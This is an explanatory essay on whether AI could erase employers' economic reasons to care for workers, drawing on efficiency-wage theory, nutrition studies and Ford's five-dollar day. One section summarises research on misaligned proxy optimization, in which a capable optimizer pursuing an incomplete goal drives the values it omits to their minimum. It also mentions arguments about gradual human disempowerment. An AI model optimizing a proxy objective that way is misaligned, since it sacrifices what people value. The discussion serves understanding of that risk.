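# How AI could remove firms' economic reasons to care for workers' welfare

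## Why a profit-seeking firm would care about its workers

Firms exist mainly to make money for their owners, yet many have paid for their workers' meals, medical care, training and comfort when no law required it. Economists usually explain this by the extra output it brings, since workers produce more when they are healthier, better fed, more skilled or more content. This extra output is the *productive return to welfare*. Artificial intelligence (AI) could remove this business reason for spending on workers, because an employer who can buy the same work from a machine may have no use for the extra output.

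In *Principles of Economics*, the economist Alfred Marshall described the link between pay and output as the most hopeful fact he knew about the future of the human race. He wrote that comparisons between countries of the old and new worlds kept showing that "highly paid labour is generally efficient and therefore not dear labour". If one worker is paid twice as much as another but produces more than twice as much, the better-paid worker costs the employer less per unit of output. In *Malnutrition and Poverty Traps*, the economist Partha Dasgupta (2015) closed a lecture with the same passage from Marshall, after setting out a model in which people have to eat before they can work.

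Marshall's hope rested partly on gains to employers and partly on the greater efficiency of workers' children and grandchildren. No firm can count on profiting from that later efficiency, so a profit-seeking firm has reason to spend on its workers only for the benefits it expects to receive itself.

### Care as maintenance

Marshall quotes an earlier version of this idea from Adam Smith, who thought that plentiful food gives a laborer strength and that the hope of a better life makes him use it. Smith's evidence was that workmen were more active where wages were high, as in England compared with Scotland and near great towns compared with remote places. This evidence is weak, since people in busy towns may produce more for reasons unrelated to their diet and be paid more as a result.

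Two centuries ago, in *A New View of Society*, Robert Owen urged his fellow factory owners to care for their workers, whom he called "vital machines", as well as they cared for their machinery, which they spent freely to keep clean, oiled and in good repair. Owen ran the mills at New Lanark in Scotland, and he reported that money spent on the workers there was already returning more than 50 percent and would soon return 100. These are a campaigner's figures for his own business, and his address to the owners gives no accounts to support them. Owen also complained that most manufacturers treated people as inferior machines, which is odd if treating them better would have returned 50 percent. Either the owners misjudged their own interest or the returns were smaller than he believed. Owen may have seen this problem, because he added that many owners were rich enough to pay for such improvements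 even at some loss.

An owner maintains a machine while it is profitable and stops when a cheaper one can do the job. His comparison with machinery implies that a firm would treat its workers the same way, though he did not draw that conclusion.

Marshall illustrates the calculation with a farmer who is considering hiring one more shepherd, with no change to his equipment or stock. The farmer expects the man to save enough lambs to add twenty sheep a year to the farm's output. Those twenty sheep are the shepherd's *marginal product*, the extra output from one more unit of an input while the other inputs stay fixed. The farmer gains by hiring him at any wage below the price of twenty sheep. If an ordinary shepherd would add only sixteen sheep and an exceptional one would add twenty, the farmer can afford to pay the exceptional one a quarter more.

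Suppose the difference between the two men comes from good food and a dry house, not talent. The farmer can then spend up to the price of four sheep a year on food and housing without losing money. Those four sheep are his reason to care about the shepherd's welfare, and their price is the most he will spend on it if he is interested only in profit.

### Profit as a proxy for what people value

Workers' health and contentment count toward a firm's profit only through their effects on revenue and cost. Profit is therefore what AI safety researchers call a *proxy objective*, a goal that counts only some of the things people care about. These researchers have studied what happens when a capable optimizer pursues such a goal. The best-known formal treatment is *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021). The paper is about AI systems, but its mathematics doesn't require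 the optimizer to be a machine.

In their model, the state of the world is a list of L attributes. A utility function U measures how good a state is for people and rises with every attribute. Resources are limited, so a state s is possible only if C(s) ≤ 0, where the cost function C also rises with every attribute. Each attribute has a minimum value. A person gives a robot a proxy for U that counts only J of the L attributes (J < L), and the robot keeps raising the proxy's value as far as resources allow.

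Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if this process settles on a final state, every omitted attribute is at its minimum there. If one were still above its minimum, the robot could lower it slightly and spend the freed resources on an attribute that the proxy includes. This would raise the proxy, so the state would not be final.

One example is a system that recommends online content. People care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of the content and the well-being of the community. Total value is the sum of these four attributes, and their squares cannot add up to more than 100. Total value is highest, at 20, when each attribute is 5. If the system counts only revenue and engagement, and the other two attributes cannot go below zero, it ends with about 7.1 of each attribute it counts and none of the others. Compared with the best state, its own score has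 risen from 10 to about 14.1, while total value has fallen from 20 to the same 14.1. A further theorem shows that the loss has no limit if, roughly, any change that goes far enough must end up either impossible or undesirable, and some omitted attribute can fall very low.

If profit is the proxy and workers' welfare is one of the omitted attributes, the model predicts that a firm will cut welfare to the lowest level it can reach. New Lanark did not work like that, and neither does a farm that feeds its shepherds well. The prediction fails in these cases because it relies on the assumption that C rises with every attribute, so that more of anything always leaves fewer resources for everything else. That assumption is false where welfare raises output.

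Suppose instead that spending h dollars a day on a worker's welfare raises the value of the worker's daily output by 8√h dollars. The firm's net gain is 8√h − h dollars. An extra dollar of spending brings in 4/√h dollars, which is more than a dollar as long as h is below 16. Below that level, cutting welfare costs the firm more than it saves, so the step in the proof where the robot frees resources fails. A firm that cares only about profit will spend 16 dollars a day on the worker's welfare and get 32 back.

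Above 16 dollars the theorem's logic applies again, because the next dollar spent on comfort brings in less than a dollar. The firm will not spend it, however much the worker would value it. The best amount to spend also depends on the value of the work. If the price of the worker's output halves, the return on welfare spending drops to 4√h and the best amount falls from 16 dollars to 4. If the output becomes worthless to the firm, the best amount is zero.

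### Pulling valued things apart

The model also assumes that the optimizer can set each attribute separately, within the limits of its resources. Real optimizers choose actions, and one action usually changes many attributes. It is hard to raise one thing that people value without raising others that tend to come with it, and harder to raise several while letting a single omitted one drop. This is a reason to think that imperfect goals do limited harm in practice. A weak optimizer with a roughly correct goal does fairly well on the things the goal omits, because it cannot find actions that improve what the goal includes without also improving what it omits.

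The same reasoning becomes pessimistic as optimizers grow more capable. A stronger optimizer is better at separating things that usually go together, so people can safely leave less error in its goal, and the outcome depends on whether they improve the goal fast enough to keep up. For firms, the separation that matters is between output and the condition of the people who produce it. A mill owner in Owen's day could not run a mill without workers who were well enough to work in it, but AI may make that possible. *Meditations on Moloch*, an essay by Scott Alexander (2014), makes the related argument that competition rewards whoever sacrifices some other value for an advantage. In his account, spare resources, physical limits and coordination hold this process back, and technology weakens all of them.

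The philosopher Sven Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, likewise warns that correlations between a proxy and the thing people want are fragile and can vanish under optimization. His main contribution is to argue that the theorem about unlimited loss establishes less than it seems to. The theorem shows that pursuing a proxy would be disastrous if some omitted attribute could fall far enough, but in practice there may be a limit to how far it can fall. The theorem also doesn't apply to measures of value that have a lower limit, although pursuing a proxy can clearly do harm in those cases too.

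Neth's example has two goods, happiness and beauty, but they could also stand for profit (x) and workers' welfare (y). Total value is x + y, neither good can go below zero, and resources limit them so that 2^x + 2^y ≤ 20. Total value is highest with about 3.32 of each. An optimizer that counts only profit ends with about 4.25 of profit and no welfare. If a society began with 3 of each, its total value falls from 6 to 4.25. If it began with 2 of each, Neth writes that "the lower bound rescues us." Welfare can fall by only 2 while profit rises by about 2.25, so total value rises slightly, from 4 to 4.25.

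The height of the floor matters a great deal. If welfare in the example can't fall below 3 and everything else stays the same, the optimizer still maximizes only profit, but it now ends with about 3.58 of profit and 3 of welfare. The total is 6.58, against a best possible 6.64.

Neth proposes replacing the original conditions with one he calls Actual Balance. It holds when some attribute omitted from the proxy is above its minimum today and every possible state with that attribute at its minimum is worse than today. Under that condition, an optimizer that pursues the proxy all the way leaves people worse off than if it had done nothing. The result concerns the long run and doesn't establish how fast the decline would come. Whether Actual Balance holds for workers' welfare depends on the minimum. The condition is easy to believe if the minimum is destitution, but it may well be false if people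 have a decent income from outside their job. Neth also keeps the assumption that more of any attribute always requires resources, so his warning applies to a firm only once spending on welfare no longer pays for itself.

### Complements and substitutes

Welfare has a productive return if more of it brings more output. Two things are *complements* if having more of one raises the value of having more of the other. Summing up the happy case as "welfare and profit are complements" confuses these two claims. Suppose a firm's output depends on welfare, h, and the number of machines, k. If output is h + k, more welfare raises output by the same amount whether the firm has one machine or a thousand, so welfare has a productive return but isn't a complement to machines. If output is h × k, the two are complements, because each new machine raises the amount that a unit of welfare adds.

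*Substitutes* are inputs that can do each other's work, so when one gets cheaper, demand for the other falls. Marshall gives examples of both relations. In his day an express locomotive needed exactly one driver, so a railway that bought another locomotive needed another driver. Elsewhere in *Principles of Economics*, he described a general "principle of substitution", by which businesses compare what people and machines can do for their cost and use more of whichever does better.

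Even perfect evidence that welfare spending has been profitable in the past would not show whether AI will raise or lower its return. On Marshall's farm, good food and housing let the shepherd save four more sheep a year. If the farmer enlarges the flock, there are more lambs to save, and the same food and housing are worth more to him. If he puts up a cheap fence that prevents the same losses, they are worth less. The return starts at four sheep in both cases, so he could not have used it to predict which way it would move. AI could raise the return as the larger flock does, by letting each worker handle more, or lower it as the fence does, by doing the worker's tasks.

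### The argument in five premises

The worry about AI and workers' welfare can now take a form that shows where people disagree:

1. Firms pursue profit.
2. They have spent money on workers' welfare because it paid.
3. AI will do the work for less than workers cost.
4. Spending on workers' welfare will then stop paying.
5. Nothing else protects workers' welfare as well as the employer's interest did.

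If all five premises are true, workers' welfare will fall. The claim that firms pursue profit is a simplification, as Owen's willingness to accept some loss suggests, but competition makes it harder for owners to act as he did. The argument depends more on the next premise's claim about why firms spend on workers. Firms also do so when a law or a union forces them to, and to the extent that this explains the spending, AI does not directly remove the reason for it.

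*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes scenarios in which people gradually lose influence to AI for assuming unhindered technical progress. It considers such progress very unlikely because society affects how technology develops. This is a good objection to confident forecasts that AI will take over all human work, but a weaker one to the prediction about AI's cost, which does not require a singularity. Employers compare the prices of AI and human labor task by task, and AI can become cheaper than workers in one occupation while remaining useless in another.

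For the same reason, cheap AI would not necessarily end firms' spending on workers' welfare. If AI takes over some of a worker's tasks and makes the remaining ones more valuable, the employer has more reason to keep that worker healthy and well trained. AI can be expected to end this spending only where it replaces the worker entirely or lowers the value of the work that remains.

The last premise links firms' motives to people's lives. Without it, the other four show only that employers lose one reason to spend on workers, and a high enough floor from another source could leave workers no worse off. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) gives reason to doubt that such floors would last on their own. It argues that economies and states serve human interests partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these systems cannot run without human labor and thought. The second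 influence is easy to overlook because nobody has seen a society without it. The paper also argues that losing it would weaken the first. For instance, a household that no longer earns a wage has less to spend and therefore less influence as a customer.

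## Wages that keep workers fed and fit to work

Food is the simplest example of how better welfare can make workers more productive. A person who eats too little can't do a full day of heavy work, so an employer in a very poor place may get more for its money by paying people enough to eat properly. *Productivity, Wages and Nutrition* (Bliss and Stern, 1978) says the economist Harvey Leibenstein seems to have been the first to work this idea out in detail, in 1957. He argued that at very low wages people get so little done that employers run short of labor, while at higher wages each person gets so much more done that there are more workers than employers need.

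James Mirrlees and Joseph Stiglitz formalized the argument in the mid-1970s. Bliss and Stern added workers who own some land and compared the theory with what they saw in an Indian village. In 1986 and 1987, Dasgupta and Debraj Ray published a model of a whole economy in which people's assets partly determine who works and who goes hungry.

### The cheapest wage per task

In the version in Dasgupta's lecture, a person at rest uses a fixed amount of energy each day, I*, and someone who takes in no more than that can do no work. Above I*, a person who eats an amount I does λ(I) tasks a day. Each extra unit of food increases the number of tasks, but by less than the one before. The worker has no other income and spends the whole wage on food, so I is also the wage.

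The employer wants the lowest *cost per task*, which is the wage divided by the number of tasks the worker completes, I/λ(I). Setting the derivative of this ratio to zero gives the condition for the cheapest wage:

λ′(I) = λ(I)/I

The left side is the number of extra tasks the employer gets from one more dollar of pay, and the right side is the average number of tasks per dollar. A raise lowers the cost per task as long as the next dollar brings in more tasks than the average dollar, and increases it once the next dollar brings in fewer. The condition also means that at the wage where each task costs least, a 1 percent raise brings exactly 1 percent more work. If that wage is higher than the lowest one workers would accept, it is an *efficiency wage*, which the employer pays because it lowers the cost of each unit of work.

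As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose that the body's upkeep costs $4 a day and that λ = √(I − 4).

| Daily wage | Tasks per day | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| $5 | 1.00 | $5.00 |
| $6 | 1.41 | $4.24 |
| $8 | 2.00 | $4.00 |
| $13 | 3.00 | $4.33 |

The employer's cost per task is lowest at a wage of $8 a day. An employer who cut the wage to $5 because plenty of people would accept it would save $3 a day on each worker but pay $1 more for each task.

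Half of the $8 goes to keeping the worker alive. The real share, measured in calories, is larger. Bliss and Stern cite a United Nations standard that a 65-kilogram man doing moderately active work needs about 3,000 calories a day. Of these, 2,600 cover his upkeep and the least activity he can get by with, and only 400 are for the work.

Because of this fixed cost, the employer's interest in feeding people ends abruptly. Suppose an employer with no rivals has hired everyone available, and each task is worth $6 to it. It can get more work only by feeding its workers better, and its most profitable wage is $13. If the value of a task falls, the most profitable wage falls gradually, reaching $8 when a task is worth $4. Below that value no wage is profitable, because each task costs at least $4 in wages, so the employer goes from paying $8 to paying nothing. It would also pay nothing if a machine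 could do each task for $3.

### Who gets hired

Now suppose that 100 people want work, none of them has any other income, and the employer has only 120 tasks worth $4 or more. It hires 60 people at $8 each and turns away the other 40. Those 40 would take $5, but someone living on $5 a day can do only one task, so hiring them would cost the employer more per task. As Bliss and Stern explain, the unemployed cannot undercut the people who have jobs, because those people already do as much as their food allows.

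The 60 and the 40 may be exactly alike, but Dasgupta points out that the market treats them differently. Some earn enough to eat and work, while the others live off common land or odd jobs and stay too weak to compete. Sharing the jobs out at the same total cost would make things worse, because two people paid $4 each do no work, while one person paid $8 does two tasks. Dasgupta compares this with two people adrift in a boat with food for one. If they share it equally, both die, so the best they can do is toss a coin. Poor families may face a similar choice, and Bliss and Stern expect them to concentrate food on whoever has the best chance of a job.

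This kind of hunger depends on jobs being scarce. In Dasgupta's model, when labor is productive enough, everyone finds work and earns more than the efficiency wage.

Income from outside the job makes a person more likely to be hired. Someone who gets $3 a day from a small plot of land needs only $1 in wages to cover the body's upkeep. At a wage of $2, this person eats $5 worth of food and does one task, so the task costs the employer $2, half of what it would cost with the cheapest landless worker. Bliss and Stern show that an employer who can choose will hire everyone with such an income before anyone without it, so people who own nothing are the first to go without work.

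Competition among employers determines who gains from the land. A single employer that needs more workers than the landowners can supply will pay landless workers $8 and landowners $5, so that both groups eat $8 worth of food. Bliss and Stern compare this with a prison camp where some inmates receive food parcels from relatives. The camp cannot confiscate the parcels, but it can cut those inmates' rations by the same amount, which has the same effect. If many employers compete, they bid up the landowners' pay until hiring them also costs $4 per task. In the example, the landowners' wage rises to nearly $15, and they keep the whole benefit of their land.

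*Inequality, Malnutrition and Unemployment* (Dasgupta and Ray, 1985) traced unemployment to malnutrition, and malnutrition to the unequal ownership of assets. *Inequality as a Determinant of Malnutrition and Unemployment* (Dasgupta and Ray, 1987) showed that some transfers of assets or food toward the poor would raise total output and employment, provided that the economy's total assets are neither large nor small. Such transfers can raise output in the model because a person with some independent income is cheaper to employ. This result is unusual, since economists often expect redistribution to reduce output.

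### What extra food does to work

The theory claims that better-fed people do more work and that employers pay them more for that reason. These claims need separate evidence.

Bliss and Stern reviewed the nutritional research on the first claim in a companion paper. In a wartime experiment in Minnesota, 32 volunteers lived on 1,600 calories a day for 24 weeks. According to figures that Bliss and Stern reproduce from this research, someone who has lost a tenth of their body weight has 10 percent less capacity for prolonged work but does 20 percent less work. People save energy by moving less, so hunger may cut output well before they reach their physical limit. In German steelworks, monthly output per man fell from 122 to 78 tons between 1939 and 1944, as the calories available for work fell from 1,900 to 1,150 a day. The two declines are proportionally similar, but other wartime disruptions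 may also have reduced output.

These cases concern people who lost food, whereas the employer in the model is considering adding some. That is harder than it looks. When researchers in Guatemala gave sugarcane cutters a drink containing 650 extra calories a day, the men ate about 300 fewer at home. Early results suggested that they worked somewhat harder than cutters in a neighboring community who drank a low-calorie version. But later reviewers list a 1981 paper by Fernando Viteri, who led that research, and a colleague among those finding no link between nutrition and productivity.

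*The Economic Costs of Low Caloric Intake* (Schofield, 2014) describes a more careful test of adding food, a five-week randomized trial with 211 thin men who drove cycle-rickshaws for a living in Chennai, India. The control group received about 75 rupees a day in cash for taking part. The others received the same value, partly in cash and partly in snacks containing 700 calories. Schofield chose snacks that provided little nutrition beyond calories, and had the men eat them in the study office between meals so they wouldn't give the food away or skip a meal because of it.

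In the first week the two groups worked similar hours. By the fifth, the drivers who got the snacks were working about 12 percent more hours and earning about 9 percent more than the others. They also earned around 9 percent more on paid tests at the end of the trial. Their scores on the mental tests were higher from the first day, while the physical gains took weeks to appear.

The earnings result is the least certain. Drivers in the snack group were more likely to drop out in the first few days, apparently because they valued the food less than the cash, and those who left had been earning almost twice as much as the men who left the control group. This probably made the benefit of the food look smaller than it was. Under less favorable assumptions about the dropouts, however, Schofield could not rule out that the food had no effect on drivers' rickshaw earnings. The finding that they worked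 on more days held up better.

Most of the gain came from extra days of work, and earnings rose no faster than hours. A firm that pays by the day would have to pay for those extra days, so it would benefit mainly from steadier attendance. The paid tests test the theory more directly because they measured performance under fixed conditions.

Schofield's other study used the Ramadan fast, during which people in Muslim farming households in India ate about 700 fewer calories a day. The fast moves through the calendar, so it overlaps with the sowing or harvesting of a given crop only in some years. When it did, farm output fell by an amount that implies each person fasting was 20 to 40 percent less productive. Thirst, lost sleep and religious duties could explain some of this, but output also fell when the busy season came just after Ramadan, when people had caught up on sleep and water but not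 yet on food.

Studies that compare people's ordinary diets have less consistent results. In Sierra Leone, John Strauss found in 1986 that farm households with 10 percent more calories produced about 3.3 percent more. In a 1988 study that tracked individual workers in South India over time, Anil Deolalikar found that changes in how much they ate did not predict changes in their wages, but workers who became lighter for their height tended to see their pay fall. He concluded that long-term nutrition affects productivity but short-term changes in diet do not. *Working to eat, eating to work*, a post from the Indian health research organization r.i.c.e., offers two other explanations. Surveys measure calories so badly that they may miss a real effect, and illness may have caused both the weight loss and the lower pay.

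In the latest estimate for India, *Calorie Consumption and Wages*, Kumar, Singh and colleagues (2025) use national surveys from 2011–12 and find that 10 percent more calories raise daily wages by 2.5 percent. Better-paid people can buy more food, so the researchers had to separate the effect of food on wages from the effect of wages on food. They used *instruments*, which are factors that change how much people eat but affect their wages in no other way. Their instruments were the price of a calorie, the education of the head of the household and the household's spending per person.

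Household spending is a poor instrument because wages pay for much of it. The education of the household head could also affect a worker's pay through family connections, even though the researchers account for the worker's own schooling. The instruments passed a test of whether they give consistent estimates, but instruments that share the same bias can pass it too. Two results add to the doubt. The researchers expected a simple comparison to exaggerate the effect, yet their correction raised the estimate from 1.7 to 2.5 percent. They also found a larger effect among skilled and office workers (3.3 percent) than among laborers (1 percent), although laborers are the ones whose work depends on physical energy. Household income could produce this pattern even if food had no effect on productivity.

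Calories are also only one part of nutrition. Kumar and colleagues' review of earlier research includes a 1979 study in Indonesia, in which iron supplements reduced fatigue and raised productivity among iron-deficient workers. Iron fits the employer's calculation better than calories do in one respect, because people notice when they are hungry and can buy more rice, but a worker short of iron may not know why he is tired.

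The evidence indicates that food affects work among people who eat very little, but the size of the effect is uncertain and the best trial is small.

### Whether employers pay for it

The claim about wages has much weaker support. In rural Maharashtra, in western India, Subramanian and Deaton (1996), in *The Demand for Food and Calories*, found that the calories a person needs for a day's activity cost less than 5 percent of the daily wage. A worker on such a wage could still afford enough food after a large pay cut. This finding doesn't contradict the Chennai trial, since people who can afford more food may still not buy it. Over three-quarters of the people Schofield surveyed either thought that an extra meal a day would not increase their work and earnings or did not know what it would do. But the finding does mean that low pay was not the main reason workers were underfed, and that a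 raise would be an expensive way to feed them.

A rough calculation suggests that raising wages to get more work from better-fed workers is expensive. Subramanian and Deaton estimate that when a household's total spending rises by 10 percent, it consumes 3 to 5 percent more calories. If 10 percent more calories yield 3.3 percent more output, as in Strauss's study, a 10 percent raise brings less than 2 percent more work. At the efficiency wage, which minimizes the cost of a unit of labor, it would bring 10 percent more. These estimates come from different places and are weak evidence on their own, but a direct test supports the same conclusion. Using data from rural India, Swamy (1997), in *A simple test of the nutrition-based efficiency wage model*, found that a wage cut should lower the cost of a unit of labor. If so, employers were paying more than the efficiency wage for reasons unrelated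 to food.

Dalgaard and Strulik (2011) defend the theory in *A physiological foundation for the nutrition-based efficiency wage model*, which rebuilds it from biological research on how much energy bodies use. Their model predicts that people of the same size will earn the same wage even if their diets differ, so they argue that Deolalikar's finding does not refute it. They also argue that the model allows wages far above subsistence, because hard work uses much more energy than rest. But in their basic model the best wage is never more than about 2.7 times the cost of the energy a resting body needs, so that energy alone would take at least 37 percent of the wage. The figure of below 5 percent for a whole day's food is far lower.

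Supporting a family could close some of the gap. If a worker shares each meal with four other people, the employer has to pay for five meals for the worker to eat one. But most of any raise then goes to people who do no work for the employer, which makes the raise a worse investment.

Employers could avoid this by serving meals at work, and many Indian farmers did. Bliss and Stern asked 30 farmers in Palanpur, a village in northern India, why they usually paid four rupees and a meal instead of five rupees alone. Most of those who gave a reason said the meal saved the time a worker would spend going home to eat. Only one added that the meal might make him work better.

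The farmers had good reason not to think of meals as an investment. Most hired workers by the day, and because the body stores energy, much of the benefit of feeding a laborer well went to whoever hired him later. Bliss and Stern reasoned that if employers were setting wages by this theory, they would hire underfed workers for long periods to keep the gains for themselves. In Palanpur, a village of 750 people, they found one permanent laborer. Across India in 1956–57, the households of permanent farm laborers did spend about 10 percent more per person than those of casual laborers, as the theory predicts, though there could be other reasons.

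Wages also varied more than the theory predicts. If the body's needs set pay, landless workers should have earned similar real wages everywhere and in every season. In the winter of 1974–75, a day's farm work paid 2 to 3 rupees in the state of Bihar, 4 to 5 in Palanpur and 8 to 9 in Punjab. In Palanpur, the price of wheat rose by a fifth between October and January, while the daily wage fell from about 5 rupees to 4. Real wages were low around February or March, when there was little farm work and wheat was expensive because the last harvest had been about nine months earlier. Bliss and Stern note that ordinary supply and demand explains this pattern easily, while the theory does not.

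Slave owners were the employers best able to capture the gains from feeding workers, because the people they fed could not leave. Bliss and Stern cite a disputed estimate that enslaved people on plantations in the American South ate over 4,000 calories a day, about a tenth more than the rest of the population, and worked extremely hard. If that is right, the theory fits slavery better than it fits most labor markets. This interest in getting more work gave owners a reason to feed the people they enslaved, but no reason to care about anything else in their lives.

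### When people are already well fed

Even a strong link between food and work weakens as people eat better. In the worked example, someone who already has $4 a day from another source can pay for the body's upkeep without a job. The employer's cost per task then keeps falling as the wage falls to zero, so only the lowest wage the worker will accept and other employers' offers keep the wage up.

Most workers in rich countries are in this position as far as food is concerned. Bliss and Stern observe that people there who do heavy manual work buy the extra food themselves, and their employers need not consider it when setting pay. Much other work takes little physical energy. Bliss and Stern write that a good dinner may make a night watchman more alert, but that food does far more for a man shifting earth to build a dam. Dalgaard and Strulik expect technology to keep reducing the energy that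 people need at work.

Feeding workers may still bring some smaller returns. In Chennai, the immediate gains on mental tests appeared among all the drivers, whereas the physical gains went mostly to the thinnest. Schofield suggests that food could therefore still affect productivity as work becomes less physical, but every driver in the trial was thin by international standards, so the result may not apply to people who eat enough. Bliss and Stern speculate that some people concentrate badly when they miss a meal because their blood sugar falls. If one worker in ten is like this and the employer can't tell which, it might pay to run a staff canteen so that everybody eats, but this wouldn't justify a higher wage.

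In rich countries, then, very little of a worker's pay depends on the employer's need to keep that worker fed. When a firm there replaces a worker with AI, it gives up almost no extra output from having a better-fed worker, though the worker may lose the income that paid for food.

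## Wages above the market rate that secure effort and loyalty

Many employers in rich countries pay more than the lowest wage that would fill their jobs, though they rarely need to raise pay so that workers can eat enough to work. Once hired, workers still choose how hard to work, whether to stay, and whether to repay good treatment, and economists explain much of the extra pay by its effect on these choices. If a raise changes them enough to cover its cost, it is an efficiency wage, just as the nutrition wage is.

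### The no-shirking wage

*Equilibrium Unemployment as a Worker Discipline Device* (Shapiro and Stiglitz, 1984) models employers who cannot watch their workers all the time. A worker either works or shirks, and a shirker produces nothing. The employer's only punishment is dismissal. If workers could immediately find another job at the same pay, they would lose nothing by being dismissed, and everyone would shirk. One firm can prevent this by paying more than the others, but the others have the same reason to raise pay, and once they do, its wage is no longer higher than theirs. At the higher wage, however, firms hire fewer people, so some people are unemployed. A dismissed worker then has to wait for another job, which gives workers a reason not to shirk.

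The wage needed to prevent shirking depends on how much a worker gains by shirking. Let pay be measured in thousands of dollars a year, and let e be the pay that would just compensate a worker for the effort the job takes. If the employer catches shirkers at a rate of q times a year, a shirker keeps the job for 1/q years on average and avoids effort worth e/q. People will work if losing the job would cost them at least that much.

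That cost depends on how much better off an employed person is and on how long the difference lasts. With a wage of w and an unemployment benefit of z, the difference is w − e − z a year. It ends when the employed person leaves the job for unrelated reasons, which happens at a rate of b a year, or when the unemployed person finds work, at a rate of a. People also discount the future at an interest rate of r. Having a job is therefore worth (w − e − z)/(a + b + r) more than not having one. When the unemployment rate u is steady, as many people find jobs as leave them, so au = b(1 − u), and a + b equals b/u. Setting the value of the job equal to e/q gives the lowest wage at which nobody shirks:

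w = z + e + (e/q)(b/u + r)

Suppose z is 10, e is 5, b is 0.2 and r is 0.05. With q at 5, the employer takes about ten weeks on average to catch a shirker. With unemployment at 5 percent, someone out of work takes about 14 weeks to find a job. The no-shirking wage is then 19.05. Of this, 15 compensates the worker for effort and the lost benefit, and the other 4.05 is a premium for not shirking.

| Situation | q | Unemployment | Wage | Premium | Value of the job over unemployment |
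|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 5 | 5% | 19.05 | 4.05 | 1.00 |
| Better monitoring | 20 | 5% | 16.01 | 1.01 | 0.25 |
| Higher unemployment | 5 | 10% | 17.05 | 2.05 | 1.00 |

If AI monitoring raises q to 20, the employer catches shirkers in less than three weeks and can cut the premium by three-quarters, even though the same people are doing the same work. An employer can therefore lose this reason to pay well long before machines can replace any workers.

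The wage of 16.01 assumes that unemployment stays at 5 percent. In the full model, firms hire more people when labor gets cheaper, which makes new jobs easier to find and pushes the wage part of the way back up. If unemployment fell to 2.5 percent, the wage would be 17.01. Better monitoring therefore lowers both wages and unemployment, so some unemployed people gain by finding work, while people who already had jobs lose pay.

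Higher unemployment hurts workers without reducing the *worker rent*, the amount by which a job leaves a worker better off than the best alternative. The rent stays at 1 when unemployment doubles because a shirker still has the same amount to gain. Pay falls because the alternative is worse. Finding a new job now takes about 29 weeks, and employers can prevent shirking with a lower wage when workers have more to fear from unemployment. For the same reason, firms in the model offer the smallest unemployment benefits the law allows, even if their workers would greatly value the insurance, since every extra dollar of benefit adds a dollar to the wage they must pay.

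As in the nutrition model, unemployed people cannot get hired by offering to work for less. In this model, that is because an employer has no reason to believe they would work hard at a lower wage.

Instead of paying a wage premium, firms could require workers to put down a deposit and forfeit it if caught shirking. But many workers could not afford one, and a dishonest employer could invent an offense to keep the money. Shapiro and Stiglitz point out that outsiders can't easily check such a claim. A reliable automatic record of the work might let outsiders check it, which would give firms another way to avoid paying the premium. The premium also matters less where workers have a reputation to protect, so Shapiro and Stiglitz expect it to matter most in lower-paid, lower-skilled manual jobs.

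### Turnover and gift exchange

A firm that can monitor its workers perfectly may still pay them more to stay, because finding and training replacements costs money. In Steven Salop's 1979 model, firms raise wages to reduce these turnover costs. The premium lasts only as long as replacing workers is expensive. If AI lets a new hire do the job properly within a day, the firm saves little by retaining its existing workers.

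In 1982 George Akerlof described employment as partly an exchange of gifts, in which the firm pays more than it has to and the workers do more than the job requires. This could explain why many firms set work standards that most of their workers exceed. In 1990 he and Janet Yellen added that workers reduce their effort in proportion to how far their pay falls short of what they consider fair. This version of the theory is closest to what people ordinarily mean by an employer caring for its workers, because fair treatment itself leads them to work harder.

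Field experiments suggest that generous pay increases effort only briefly. In a study published in 2006, Uri Gneezy and John List hired people for a day of data entry at a university library. They advertised $12 an hour but unexpectedly paid some workers $20. Those workers entered about 27 percent more books in the first 90 minutes, but the difference disappeared later in the day. Sebastian Kube, Michel André Maréchal and Clemens Puppe ran a similar experiment, published in 2013, with workers who expected about 15 euros an hour. Raising the wage to 20 euros did not increase output, while cutting it to 10 reduced output by more than 20 percent.

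These jobs were short and offered no prospect of further work, so goodwill may matter more in a long career. Still, the results give employers a better reason to avoid pay cuts than to offer raises. People judge fairness against what they are used to. Surveys from the 1980s found that they object when a firm cuts wages because labor has become plentiful, but accept the same cut when the firm's costs have risen. Cutting pay because AI had made staff easier to replace would resemble the first case, so a firm that did this could expect resentment. But people hired later at the lower wage would not be used to a higher one, so this protection may not outlast the current workforce.

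### Ford's five-dollar day

The most famous test of these ideas began in January 1914, when Henry Ford raised the minimum pay in his Detroit car factory from about $2.34 a day to $5 and shortened the working day from nine hours to eight. He later called the change "one of the finest cost cutting moves we ever made." Raff and Summers examined whether he was right in *Did Henry Ford Pay Efficiency Wages?* (1986).

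Ford's problem before the raise was with the workers he already had. In 1913 more than 50,000 people left a workforce that averaged under 14,000, a turnover rate of 370 percent, and on a typical day a tenth of the workers were absent. He did not need the raise to fill his jobs, since there were already lines outside the factory that year. A week after the announcement, 12,000 men gathered there in freezing weather until the police turned a fire hose on them. He also wasn't trying to attract more skilled workers, since most jobs at the plant took minutes to learn.

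Turnover fell to 54 percent in 1914 and 16 percent in 1915, and absenteeism dropped from 10 percent to 2.5 percent in a year. Raff and Summers estimate that output per hour rose 40 to 70 percent above its earlier trend. The company had expected the program to cost $10 million in its first year, about half of forecast profits, but profits rose from $27 million in 1913 to $32 million in 1914 and $40 million in 1915.

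Lower turnover explains very little of Ford's raise. Raff and Summers put the cost of training a replacement at $30, which they consider a high estimate for such simple work, and allow for a recession that would have kept many men in their jobs anyway. On those figures, the fall in turnover saved Ford about 16 cents per worker per day, or 6 percent of the cost of the raise. Their most favorable figures raise this to 19 percent. Departures had other costs that are harder to count, such as not knowing how many men would turn up in the morning, but these would have to be very large to justify doubling the wage.

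Extra effort is a better explanation. William Klann, a production foreman, recalled that management wanted twice the work for twice the pay, and that "we just simply turned up the speed of the lines." But Ford had begun installing moving assembly lines in April 1913, and these would have raised output even at the old wage. An estimate that compares productivity in 1914 with the earlier trend cannot separate the two changes, so it is unknown how much of the gain came from the wage. The total gain was probably larger than estimated, because the company was also making more of its own parts, which the estimate does not include.

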